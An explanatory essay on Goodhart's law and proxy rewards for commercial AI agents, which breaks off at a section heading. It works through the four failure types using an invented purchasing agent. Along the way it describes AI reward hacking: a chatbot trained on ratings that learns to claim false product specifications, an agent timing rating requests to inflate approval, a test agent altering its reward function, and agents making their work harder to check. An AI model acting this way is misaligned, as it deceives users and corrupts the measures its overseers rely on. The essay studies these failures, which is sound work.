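# Goodhart's law and proxy objectives in reward design for commercial AI agents

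## What a proxy reward is and why companies combine several signals

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people or machines start optimising it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was discussing the money supply. The law matters for commercial AI because a company that sells an AI agent usually can't measure whether the agent helps its users, so it measures something related and optimises that.

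Suppose an office manager asks a purchasing assistant for forty desk chairs. The assistant compares offers and recommends a model, and at checkout the manager is asked for a rating from one to five stars. The company behind the assistant rewards it for five-star ratings. But the chairs arrive ten days later, and it takes another month or two to find out whether the seats sag. The rating therefore reflects how pleasant the conversation was, how convincing the description was, and what the manager could guess about the chairs. An assistant that oversells a bad chair can earn the same five stars as one that finds a good chair.

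The true goal, G, is what the manager wants (chairs that last, at a fair price). The proxy, M, is the measurable quantity that the company optimises instead, here the stars. The reward is the number that a company trains or selects a system to maximise, which in this example is the proxy. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the company pushes the system towards high proxy scores. The company can increase it by training the system for longer, for instance, or by taking the best of a hundred candidate answers instead of the best of two. A little pressure on a decent proxy probably helps, since useful assistants tend to get better ratings than useless ones, but increasing the pressure may cause problems.

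### Optimising a proxy, with and without training

OpenAI describes the standard training procedure in a post about its own models. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model a prompt, score its responses, and update it so that higher-scoring responses become more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The update doesn't depend on why a response scored well. If glowing descriptions earn stars, the model will write more of them, regardless of the chairs' quality.

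People can't score every trial response, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on a collection of human judgements to predict how people would rate a new output. That prediction then serves as the reward. It is a proxy for the human rating, which is itself a proxy for the result the company wants. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out that training a neural network turns a measure into a target by definition, so they expect AI to make old problems with metrics worse.

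But a company can also optimise a proxy without training the system on it. A ranking system computes a score for each item and puts the highest first. A product team runs an A/B test, giving different versions of the product to randomly chosen users, and keeps whichever version does better on the chosen number. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a workshop with staff from seven large content platforms, and they separate four levels at which a metric can be the objective:

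- the ranking function, which orders individual items;
- the launch decision, which typically rests on an experiment of one or two weeks;
- a team's goal over six to twelve months, which the team checks against a group of users who never received the new features;
- the company's headline goals, such as revenue or daily users.

"The platform maximises clicks" could refer to any of these. If the purchasing assistant goes through fifty launch decisions in a row, and the version with slightly better checkout ratings wins each time, those decisions put a lot of optimisation pressure on the ratings, even if nobody ever used them as a training reward.

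### Adding signals together

Few large platforms rely on one signal. The usual practice is to build a composite proxy, a sum of several signals with a chosen weight on each:

M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an observed or predicted signal, and each w is its weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, cite leaked TikTok documents with a formula of this form that combines likes, comments, playtime and plays. Facebook's and Twitter's weights have also become public.

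Companies do this because each signal is bad on its own, and bad in its own way. A purchase is hard evidence of something, but it comes late and most conversations may never produce one. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, a team from Renmin University and the retailer JD.com, ran into this with logs from working shopping agents. Their agent earns a higher reward the nearer it places the product that the customer eventually bought to the top of its list. Purchases were too sparse and too delayed to show which turn of a conversation had helped. So the team added what customers typed next, for example a complaint that the agent had ignored a stated requirement. (They train on the two kinds of feedback in sequence and don't add them up, but the motive is the same.)

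Clicks and likes are biased because most of them often come from a small minority of users. A platform can avoid this bias by surveying a random sample of users, but most items then get no answers. Platforms predict the missing answers, and one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions correlated with real responses at only about 0.2. Five of the seven platforms used such surveys despite these limits.

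Companies also combine signals because a change can have different effects in the short and long term. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that mark down clickbait and similar material. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, with around 0.4% more impressions. After two years they were less active, so a company that looked only at the first month would have removed the quality terms.

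Combining signals also has a statistical justification. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of basketball. Height correlates with skill, but among very tall people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. A weighted sum of height, athleticism, mastery of the game and experience predicts skill better. Manheim calls this only a partial solution unless someone also understands what causes the skill.

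The weights determine how much a gain in one signal counts against a loss in another. Suppose the purchasing assistant scores chairs on the predicted checkout rating, scaled from 0 to 1, and on the predicted chance that the buyer keeps the chair. Chair A gets 0.95 and 0.70, and chair B gets 0.80 and 0.90. With weights of 0.7 on the rating and 0.3 on keeping, A wins by 0.875 to 0.83. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, B wins by 0.86 to 0.80. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the order flips when the weight on the rating drops below about 0.57.

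Employees usually pick these weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement, according to Milli and colleagues. They also work out what the weights ought to be in a small model with one user and two producers, where the user benefits if the better item ranks first. When producers don't manipulate the signals, the best weight on signal j is proportional to

VFⱼ / σⱼ²

Here VF, "value-faithfulness", is how much more the signal favours the better item over the worse one, and σ² is the variance, or noise, in the prediction of that signal. In an invented example, a survey sent two months after delivery might have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.6 because so few buyers answer it, while the checkout rating has a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05. The ratios of VF to σ² are 1 and 4, so the checkout rating gets four times the weight of the survey. Even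 a company that cares only about its users can therefore have good reason to rely on plentiful, superficial data. The formula also requires an outside estimate of what users really value, which the company lacked in the first place.

The debate over composite measures is older than recommender systems. In a 1956 paper on performance measures in organisations, summarised by the accounting professor James R. Martin, V. F. Ridgway argued that people given several separate measures have to guess how much of one to give up for another, whereas a composite requires someone to state the weights. He thought composites could still do damage, citing a US Air Force scheme that caused tension, low morale and antagonism between crews. Thomas and Uminsky prefer to keep several metrics separate rather than combine them into one score. That seems right for a board reviewing a product, but a ranking system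 has to put items in order, so someone has to settle the trade-offs in numbers.

### Three gaps between signal and benefit

Combining signals helps less when they all err in the same direction. One common source of error is that companies rely heavily on engagement, meaning observable use such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits, and treat it as a record of what users want. Engagement often differs from stated preference, which is what users say they want when asked.

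Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain the disagreement with a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest finishes the bowl without thinking, and the host refills it, though the guest would rather the host had taken it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post or video, there is a probability p that the impulsive self carries straight on to the next, and a probability q that the reflective self is still getting something out of the session. A rise in either makes sessions longer. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which one rose, and if it was p, the user may well be worse off. They assume that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, which a reader could dispute, but anyone who thinks the distinction matters still has to find a way to tell p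 from q.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found field evidence for the gap in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected tweets from 806 Twitter users. For each user, they compared the first ten tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with the ten most recent from accounts the user followed, and asked whether the user wanted to see more tweets like each one. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the engagement ranking increased time on the site, but users did not prefer the political tweets it picked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a way to find the gap in individuals. Young adults scrolled a mock feed of eight posts for one minute and divided a fixed budget of coins among types of content. Participants showed a gap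 if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none.

Survey answers are imperfect proxies too. When the Twitter researchers re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, they found less anger and hostility, but possibly more material that agreed with what users already believed.

A sincere answer can also be wrong because it comes too early. The chair example showed this gap between immediate and later satisfaction, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied almost the same case in *RLHS*. Their chatbot advises a shopper who has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the products' full specifications. Utility is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. The team trained small Llama models on ratings that a larger model, playing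 the shopper, gave at the end of the conversation. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim 8K resolution for televisions that lacked it.

The researchers then ran a study with 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings that a simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase.

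| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew if the product fitted | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

As the top row shows, a company comparing these two chatbots by their checkout ratings would have found practically no difference and might have shipped the worse one. The study is limited because participants shopped for a product that met an assigned requirement and read pre-generated replies. A real buyer with money at stake might check the specifications elsewhere.

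The remaining gap is between the user's interest and the firm's. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm's objective as a mix of making users better off and transferring value from users to the firm. If the purchasing assistant's maker earns a commission on each sale, a more expensive chair may be better for the maker and worse for the office. Bad recommendations can also arise without this conflict, though people often blame it alone. In the crisps model, the platform aims only at its users' welfare and still makes bad recommendations, so better incentives would not close the behavioural gap.

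Zhang and colleagues treat a purchase as reliable evidence that the agent met the customer's needs. But a purchase is also revenue, and it happens before the customer has used the product. Their agent learns from logs of past purchases, so training doesn't directly reward it for persuading a live customer to buy. Still, unless the company records returns and uses them, a satisfied buyer looks the same in the logs as one who later returned the item.

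### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern claimed

Goodhart's remark came out of a policy failure. British monetary authorities adopted a new approach in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes running it as troublesome. His later first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains that central banks wanted to control inflation, so each targeted the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

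Goodhart's claim is about a correlation, whereas the American social scientist Donald Campbell, who Manheim thinks had the idea first, made a claim about people. Campbell argued that the more heavily a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on that test. The scores stopped being informative, and the teaching also got worse, a harm that Goodhart's sentence doesn't cover.

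The best-known version of the law came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, and draws on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Goodhart regards it as a restatement of the same concept, but it is broader, because it applies to any measure used as a target, without requiring a statistical relationship, and drops his qualifier "tend to". Taken literally, it implies that every proxy reward is a bad measure from the first day of training. That is too strong, since a checkout rating can be a fair guide under light optimization pressure and a terrible one under heavy pressure. Strathern's version also gives no mechanism for the failure, and later writers have distinguished at least four.

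## The four ways a proxy fails, worked through for one purchasing agent

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a December 2017 blog post that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant turned the post into a short paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018, revised 2019), with simple models and several subtypes. Writers on AI still use the four categories. For example, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites them all.

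In *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the 2018 paper, Garrabrant illustrates all four failures with height and basketball. The best players are unlikely to be the tallest (regressional Goodhart). The tallest person on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Practising basketball won't make someone taller (causal). Hopeful players might lie about their height (adversarial).

Manheim and Garrabrant use "regulator" for whoever chooses the measure and acts on it. The regulator accepts the states of the world in which the proxy M exceeds a threshold, and raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure.

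To see how this works in a business, give the purchasing assistant more authority. It now buys for a whole firm and picks the supplier with the highest value of

M = w₁ × cheapness + w₂ × supplier's rating + w₃ × user approval

The supplier's rating comes from other buyers on an online marketplace, and user approval comes from the employees who asked for the goods. G is the value the firm actually gets from the goods over their lifetime, minus the price. All the figures for this agent are invented.

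### Regressional: part of a high score is luck

The simplest model is M = G + noise, where M is the supplier's score and G is its true value to the company. A supplier's rating may rest on only eleven reviews, or may have come from an employee who was in a good mood. Suppliers reach the top of the list partly on quality and partly on luck, so the top scorer is usually not as good as its score suggests.

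How much worse it is depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and zero on average (zero being the average supplier). Split G into a part that moves with the score and a remainder R:

G = kM + R

Choose k so that R doesn't correlate with M. That requires k to be the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. The covariance is var(G), because the noise has nothing to do with G, and the variance of M is var(G) + var(noise). For jointly normal variables, zero correlation means independence, so R averages zero whatever the score is. Therefore

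E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

The left-hand side is the average true value of suppliers whose score is m. If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, so the firm should expect any supplier's true value to be half its score.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 standard normal draws as 5.015. By symmetry, as Cook notes elsewhere, the highest draw averages half of that, or 2.51. The scores of the 100 suppliers here have variance 2, so the top score averages √2 times as much, or about 3.55. That supplier's true value averages about 1.77.

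| Suppliers compared | Average top score | Average true value of the top scorer | Average true value of the best supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

The overestimate grows as the agent compares more suppliers, but so does the value that the firm gets. A higher M still means a higher expected G, so the agent should still pick the top scorer. However, the top score is too high to use as a forecast, and a finance director who budgets for 3.55 will be disappointed. Bidders and buyers in tenders know a version of this problem as the winner's curse.

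This advice assumes that all the scores are equally noisy. Suppose a new supplier with few reviews scores 3.0, with a noise variance of 2, and an established one scores 2.2, with a noise variance of 0.5. The formula gives expected values of 1.0 and about 1.47, so the established supplier is the better choice despite its lower score. Ranking by the corrected value instead of the raw score requires only an estimate of the noise in each score.

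*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the normal case "benign". It proves that as the threshold on M rises, the expected value of G grows without limit, even though the correlation between G and M among the remaining candidates falls towards zero. With both variances at 1, the correlation is 0.71 across all suppliers and 0.38 within the top-scoring tenth. The score therefore works well for producing a shortlist but rather poorly for ranking the suppliers on it. The proof also allows the error to depend on the goal, provided that G varies more than the error. It doesn't apply to heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are much more common than under a normal distribution.

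A firm can detect regressional Goodhart by scoring its chosen suppliers again with fresh data. If their scores fall from 3.55 to about 1.77, the suppliers probably haven't got worse. Recoveries can also be misread. Mateusz points out in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* that people who act on an unusual reading may credit their action when the next reading returns to normal. For example, a manager who reprimands a supplier for an unlucky low score will probably see the score recover, and may conclude that the reprimand caused the improvement.

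Better measurement reduces the problem. Averaging four independent scores for each supplier cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.25, and the true value of the top scorer among 100 rises from 1.77 to about 2.24. Adding suppliers doesn't make any score more accurate. Adding reviews doesn't correct an error that the reviewers share, so a thousand reviewers writing on delivery day will all miss the sagging seat.

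### Extremal: the best scores come from unusual places

Extremal Goodhart occurs when extreme proxy scores arise in conditions where the usual link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. In "model insufficiency", the regulator's fitted relationship is roughly right for ordinary cases but too simple for extreme ones. In a "change in regime", the fitted relationship is correct where the regulator observed it, but a different process operates beyond some boundary.

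Suppose the firm has bought a £150 chair at discounts of up to £20. The true benefit of a discount of s pounds is s − s²/100, because sellers who lower the price also use less foam and, eventually, a weaker frame. A £10 discount is worth £9 and a £20 discount is worth £16, so a straight line of about 80p per pound fits the firm's records well. On that line, an £80 discount would be worth £64, but its true benefit is only £16. Beyond £50, every further pound off makes the purchase worse. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the same error in machine learning, where developers fit a simple curve because the more complicated terms are too small to notice in the available data.

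A change of regime would be more abrupt. Suppose that cheaper is better value among genuine chairs, but the offers below £60 are counterfeits. The firm could understand genuine chairs perfectly and still get this wrong. Similarly, a wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary winds may read too low in a storm that exceeds the speed it was designed for.

Comparing more offers makes the agent more likely to buy a counterfeit if counterfeits are cheap enough to win on the total score. If one offer in a thousand is a counterfeit, an agent that compares 20 offers encounters at least one about 2% of the time, while an agent that compares 5,000 does so more than 99% of the time. There are too few counterfeits to change the overall correlation between price and value much. As Garrabrant notes, very high proxy scores can go with low true values without disturbing the correlation, because such cases are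 so rare. Extra searching makes the firm worse off here, whereas with ordinary noise it still helps, though less than the scores suggest.

A random audit would probably miss counterfeits, since a sample of 200 offers from the catalogue would contain none about 82% of the time. The firm should instead inspect the purchases with the highest scores and flag any offer priced outside the range on which it based the scoring rule.

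The agent can also search less hard. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes "quantilizers", which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of the options instead of always taking the top one. If the purchasing agent picks at random from the top tenth, its chance of buying a counterfeit is at most 1%. But in the noise-only example, a random pick from the top tenth has an average true value of about 1.24, compared with 1.77 for the top scorer. A firm with noisy scores and no counterfeits would lose almost a third of its gain and get no protection in return, so it should find out whether counterfeits are a problem before using a quantilizer.

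Another thousand purchases at ordinary prices would make the firm more confident about ordinary prices but no less uncertain about the cheapest offers. It would learn far more by buying five of the cheapest chairs and taking them apart.

### Causal: raising the proxy breaks the link

So far the agent has only chosen among suppliers as it found them. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention to raise the proxy breaks or bypasses the link that made the proxy informative. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even if the regulator's model of the world was correct beforehand. In their example, a builder uses a good model of wind speeds to place windmills. If the builder puts up enough of them in one area, they change the wind and the model no longer applies.

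They describe three kinds of intervention, which differ in where the regulator acts.

In a shared-cause intervention, the regulator acts on something that affects both the goal and the proxy. Employees who describe their needs clearly tend to get suitable goods, and they also tend to approve of the agent. Suppose the firm notices this and makes everyone fill in a detailed request form. Purchases may well improve, but approval becomes a worse measure for the next decision. Approval and value went together because both depended on how clear the request was. Once every request is clear, the remaining differences in approval come from other things, such as how quickly the goods arrived.

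In an intermediary intervention, the regulator acts on a step between the goal and the proxy. Good chairs lead to few returns, and few returns lead to a high supplier rating. If the firm makes returns harder, for instance by requiring the original packaging, returns fall for every supplier and ratings rise. The chairs haven't changed, and to the extent that ratings were based on returns, they no longer depend on the quality of the chairs.

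Metric manipulation means changing the proxy directly without changing anything else, as when a teacher alters grades. The purchasing agent can get much the same result without falsifying anything if it is allowed to choose when to ask for ratings. Suppose employees give an average of 4.6 stars just after the agent announces a saving, but 3.9 stars a month after delivery. If approval is part of the training reward, asking right after the announcement earns more reward, so training makes it more common even if nobody planned it. Average approval can rise by up to 0.7 stars with no change in what the firm buys.

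*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* shows a cruder version in a small test environment called Rocks and Diamonds. The agent is supposed to deliver diamonds to a goal area, but it can alter the reward function so that rocks count too, which raises the reward without increasing the number of diamonds delivered. In both cases, the agent changes a variable (the timing or the reward function) that affects the proxy independently of the goal.

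Old records won't reveal the timing problem, because they come from a period when employees gave ratings at no particular time and approval did track value. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, argues more generally that a correlation doesn't show whether raising a proxy will keep improving the target as optimization pressure increases. To test this, the firm could let the agent choose when employees rate a random half of its orders, have them rate the other half 30 days after delivery, and check a year later how the goods have held up. If the first group has higher approval and equally worn-out chairs, the extra approval came from the timing.

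The obvious remedy is to have a separate system send the survey on a fixed date, so that the agent can't choose the timing. More generally, Manheim recommends "causal forethought", which means working out how a metric is supposed to lead to the goal before rewarding anyone for it. His example is a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for asking them. The students will then ask many questions, including some that get in the way of learning.

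Even if the firm collected a million more ratings when people hear about a discount, it would only learn more precisely how they feel at that moment.

### Adversarial: other people respond to the proxy

Sellers have their own goals, and they can find out how the agent chooses. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish sellers who exploit a metric to serve goals they already had from sellers whose goals the regulator has changed by attaching a reward to the metric.

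They call the exploitation of a known metric "adversarial misalignment", and give a simple model of it. The regulator's metric is

M_R = G_R + X

where X is a component that has nothing to do with the regulator's goal. The other party sees this and selects for

M_A = G_A · X

that is, for cases where its own gain, G_A, coincides with a large X. Let X be the undeserved part of a listing's star rating. A seller with a warehouse full of poor chairs looks for an old listing with a flattering rating and sells the chairs under it. Across all listings on the marketplace, the seller's gain needn't correlate with its metric at all. Among the listings that the agent buys from, it does, because the agent has selected for X without meaning to. The seller can also buy reviews, and so create X where there was none.

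The other situation is the "cobra effect", in which the regulator gives the other party a new goal. The name comes from a story, which may not be true, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Suppose the firm promises faster payment to any supplier rated above 4.8. A family business that had never thought about its rating now has a financial reason to raise it, so it buys reviews too. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "normal" cobra effect, because the supplier raises the metric through a cause that the firm's model left out. They also describe a "non-causal" version in which the other party only selects, as the family business would if it stopped taking orders from customers who tend to leave low ratings.

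Bought reviews look the same in both situations, but the firm can do more about the family business. If the firm drops the faster payment, the family business no longer has a reason to buy reviews, while the seller with the warehouse will keep buying them. This distinction may weaken if many firms use similar agents, because being chosen by the agents is then a large reward in itself.

To detect this kind of failure, the firm needs a second measure that sellers don't know about or can't influence, such as an inspection by its own staff. If public ratings and private inspections agreed before the scoring rule became known but diverged afterward, sellers have probably adapted to the rule.

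To stop participants from gaming a metric, Manheim suggests keeping it secret, randomising its weights, or choosing some weights only after participants have acted. Secrecy tends not to last, because participants can infer the metric from what gets rewarded. Random weights are less well aligned with the goal than carefully chosen ones. Participants may also find any of these methods unfair, which matters if the firm wants honest suppliers to keep bidding. The firm could instead count only reviews from buyers it can verify, which makes fake reviews more expensive.

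Picking at random from the top tenth doesn't help much here. It worked against counterfeits because they were rare. If sellers with bought reviews make up half of the top tenth, they will get half of the orders. Manheim's paper on multiparty failures makes the general point that limiting one's own optimisation can prevent accidents but is not an effective defence against someone out to exploit the system. Collecting more reviews from the same open marketplace won't help either, because some of the new ones will be fake too.

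The AI agent itself can also exploit the proxy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes an agent that games a fixed evaluation from one that makes the evaluation worse. In the first case, the agent shifts its effort towards whatever the firm checks, and the firm can respond by checking more things. In the second, a more capable agent might produce work that is harder to check, such as a forty-page justification for each purchase that no manager has time to read. The paper presents its claims about the second case as conjectures.

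### When a failure fits several labels

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, as they do when a seller buys reviews. The purchased reviews add error to the rating. They may also give the listing a record that no honest listing has ever had, such as three thousand perfect reviews in a month. The seller raises the rating without improving the chairs, and does so because of how the purchasing agent chooses, so the case fits all four variants. *Classifying specification problems* similarly concludes that an adversary can exploit any gap between the proxy and the goal, and so can take advantage of the other three effects.

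The boundary between regressional and extremal failures is also unclear. Suppose the firm has overlooked that a supplier's rating depends on courier speed as well as on its goods. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, if courier speed varies across suppliers in the way the firm assumed random error would, the oversight just adds noise, and the failure is regressional. If courier speed hardly matters until deliveries become extremely fast, and then dominates the rating, the failure is extremal.

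The labels suggest different tests, so they are useful even without settling which one is correct. For example, the firm could respond to the counterfeit chairs below £60 by refusing all offers under that price. If the bad offers were instead discontinued stock with a defect, the price floor would keep working. If they came from counterfeiters who watch what sells, the counterfeiters would soon offer the same chairs at £61. The firm's records from before the change would look identical in both cases, so only the response to the floor would show whether the problem was adversarial.

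### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law at all. If taller people are better at basketball on average, even among very tall people, then height was an imperfect measure of ability before anyone selected for it and is no worse afterwards. It is already well known that imperfect measures lead to imperfect choices, and the post suggests reserving the term for cases where optimisation fails by more than the unavoidable error from an imperfect correlation.

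This objection seems mostly correct, though that depends on what is supposed to collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse. The correlation does fall among high scorers, as the post acknowledges, though it suggests Garrabrant probably didn't have this in mind. But in the purchasing example with equal noise, a supplier that scores one point higher is worth half a point more on average, both at the top of the list and in the middle, and that is what matters when choosing a supplier. A footnote in the paper also partly concedes the objection, saying that the categories don't match what Goodhart and the others originally discussed because nobody had laid out the original terms formally.

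The regressional formula is still useful as a baseline. If a firm's top suppliers drop from 3.55 to 1.77 when it scores them again, noise explains the whole drop. If they drop to 0.5, the firm has lost more than noise predicts and should look for one of the other mechanisms. This is close to the narrower definition that the post proposes.

The post's other main complaint is that "adversarial" is too broad. It also notes that the other categories describe statistical relationships while this one describes agents, which makes it hard to show that the four don't overlap or that they cover everything. The author comes to accept the mixed definitions as probably the best available, but still wants the adversarial category divided up. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described adversarial Goodhart as less clear than the other modes. His paper on multiparty failures divides such cases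 into five modes, which would look something like this for purchasing agents:

- accidental steering, where forty firms' agents all choose the same excellent factory, which takes on too many orders and starts cutting corners;
- coordination failure, where the agents of two departments in one firm bid against each other for the same chairs;
- adversarial optimisation, where a seller studies the scoring rule and offers goods where it is weakest;
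- input spoofing and filtering, where a seller posts false reviews or discourages unhappy customers from posting real ones;
- goal co-option, where someone gets into the agent's systems and changes the scoring rule or the stored ratings.

This list shows why the objection is a good one. When forty agents overload a factory, nobody is cheating, so a fraud investigation would find nothing. The remedy is to spread the orders. Goal co-option is a computer security problem and might have little to do with the choice of metric. Manheim argues that all these multi-agent failures still work through the single-agent mechanisms, triggered by conflicting goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure, while the other three labels describe how the proxy went wrong, and a useful diagnosis would include both.

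Later writers haven't always kept to the original definitions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the variants to coding agents and defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure. Its example is an agent that is told to make code fast and ends up writing code that is fast but impossible to maintain. That sounds more like extremal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, since nothing in the example depends on noise. A company that reads "regressional" in a report and concludes the problem is benign could be badly wrong.

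Mateusz proposes a different classification. He treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about a causal diagram's structure (what affects what), its functions (by how much) or its randomness. The diagram may have been wrong from the start, it may have gone out of date, or the intervention itself may have made it wrong. Extremal Goodhart is then an error about a function, and causal Goodhart is usually an error about structure. This classification is tidier than the original four categories. Mateusz also disagrees with Manheim and Garrabrant about the windmills. He holds that a builder who left out the windmills' effect on the wind had an incomplete diagram to begin with, which seems the better account.

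His treatment of adversaries is less convincing. He classes adversarial Goodhart as a case of the environment changing after the agent has learned about it, which describes both sellers who buy reviews and a timber shortage. After a timber shortage, a firm can update its diagram and expect the new one to hold until something unrelated happens. But updating the diagram in response to the sellers gives them a reason to change their behaviour again.

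## How far a proxy can be optimised before the true goal suffers

A proxy can be a good guide on average and still give its highest score to a bad answer. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible outputs of a language model. Each has a true quality and a score on some spurious feature that raters happened to reward. The reward is

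reward = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × spurious score

| Output | Share before training | Quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third output has the lowest quality but receives the highest reward. The untrained model rarely produces it, so reward and quality correlate at about 0.88 across that model's outputs, and a developer who checked a sample would probably approve of the reward.

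Gans models training as multiplying each output's share by exp(reward/λ) and rescaling the shares to add up to one, so a smaller λ means more optimisation pressure. He gives the average quality in the first and last rows of the table, 0.743 and 0.4, and the rows between them follow from his formula.

| λ | Average reward | Average quality | Share of the worst output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
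| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 4% |
| 0.035 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 69% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 100% |

The reward rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Quality peaks at about 0.86 and then falls well below where it started.

Errors in the weights of a composite proxy also matter much more under heavy optimisation pressure than under light pressure. Under full optimisation, raising the weight on quality from 0.6 to 0.62 would make the first output receive the highest reward, and average quality would rise to 0.9. At λ = 0.1, the same change would raise average quality only from 0.824 to 0.831.

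The same problem arises when a company uses the reward to select outputs without training the model. If it samples five outputs and shows the one with the highest reward, average quality is about 0.84. With a hundred samples, average quality is about 0.47, because the third output nearly always appears among them and has the highest reward.

### Proxies that leave something out

Many proxies fail because they omit part of what users want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several attributes that all contribute to a person's utility, where the proxy covers only some of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such proxy indefinitely makes overall utility arbitrarily low. Roughly, the attributes must draw on the same resources, so that increasing a rewarded attribute eventually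 reduces an omitted one, and theharm from losing an omitted attribute must be able to exceed any gain from the others.

Suppose the purchasing assistant has ten minutes for each order, divided between checking the products and polishing its recommendation. The proxy rewards only the polish, but the true value is the sum of the logarithms of the minutes spent on each task.

| Minutes polishing | Minutes checking | True value |
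|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

As checking approaches zero, the true value falls without limit. If the value were instead the sum of the two square roots, the assistant would still stop checking altogether, but the value would only drop from 4.24 to 3.16. The omitted attribute declines because it competes for resources, and the shape of the true goal determines how much harm that does. Adding a fifth signal to a composite proxy gives a company little protection if a sixth attribute matters and uses the same time or money.

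Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that utility can be higher if the reward can refer to the full state of the world, or if the person can update the proxy over time. Updating the proxy is easier for a company, which could start to reward checking once returns go up.

A proxy can also fail by rewarding a useful step too much. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct everywhere except at an intermediate goal, where it gives a twentieth of the final goal's reward. After reaching the final goal, the agent goes a very long time without reward, so it gets more reward on average by staying at the intermediate goal forever. Similarly, a shopping assistant that received a small reward for every item on a shortlist might keep adding items without ever helping the customer buy one.

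### Measuring the curve in language models

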